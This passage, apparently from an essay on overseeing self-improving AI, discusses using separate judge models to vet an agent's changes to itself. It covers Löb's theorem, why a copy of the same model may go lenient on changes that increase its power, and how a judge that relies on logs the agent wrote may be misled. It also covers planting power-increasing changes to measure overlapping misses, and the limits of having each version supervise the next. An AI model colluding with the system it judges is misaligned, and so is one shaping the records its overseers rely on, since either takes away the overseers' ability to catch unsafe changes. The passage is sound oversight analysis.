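Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, but a separate judge can avoid this obstacle. A judge with stronger axioms, or a person who has studied the proof checker, can conclude that the system's proofs are reliable. The judge cannot prove the same about its own reasoning, so people need other grounds for trusting it. Unless they can inspect the judge, the regress of classifiers returns, with each classifier needing another to check it.

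A separate judge also has less motive to be lenient, as long as it gains nothing from the change. A second copy of the same model may still have that motive, since it probably has the same goals as the first, and it gains directly if the developer applies each cleared change to both. A model from another company has less to gain, but it may have to rely on logs that the agent wrote. It may also have less information about the agent's habits, such as how often the agent runs out of attempts on bugs it has nearly fixed.

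A separate judge catches more of the changes that increase the system's power only where its mistakes differ from the agent's. A developer can estimate how much their mistakes overlap by planting changes known to increase power and counting how many both miss.

The Vingean principle applies to independent judges too. A judge less capable than the new version cannot foresee that version's actions in detail. Christiano's proposal that old versions should supervise new ones works best when the two are close in ability. If the original version judges all ten of his improvements, it ends up evaluating a system almost 14 times as productive as itself. The developer could instead have each version judge the next, so that the gap never exceeds 30%. But the judge would then be a near copy of the system it was judging, with many of the same blind spots and perhaps the same reasons to be lenient.
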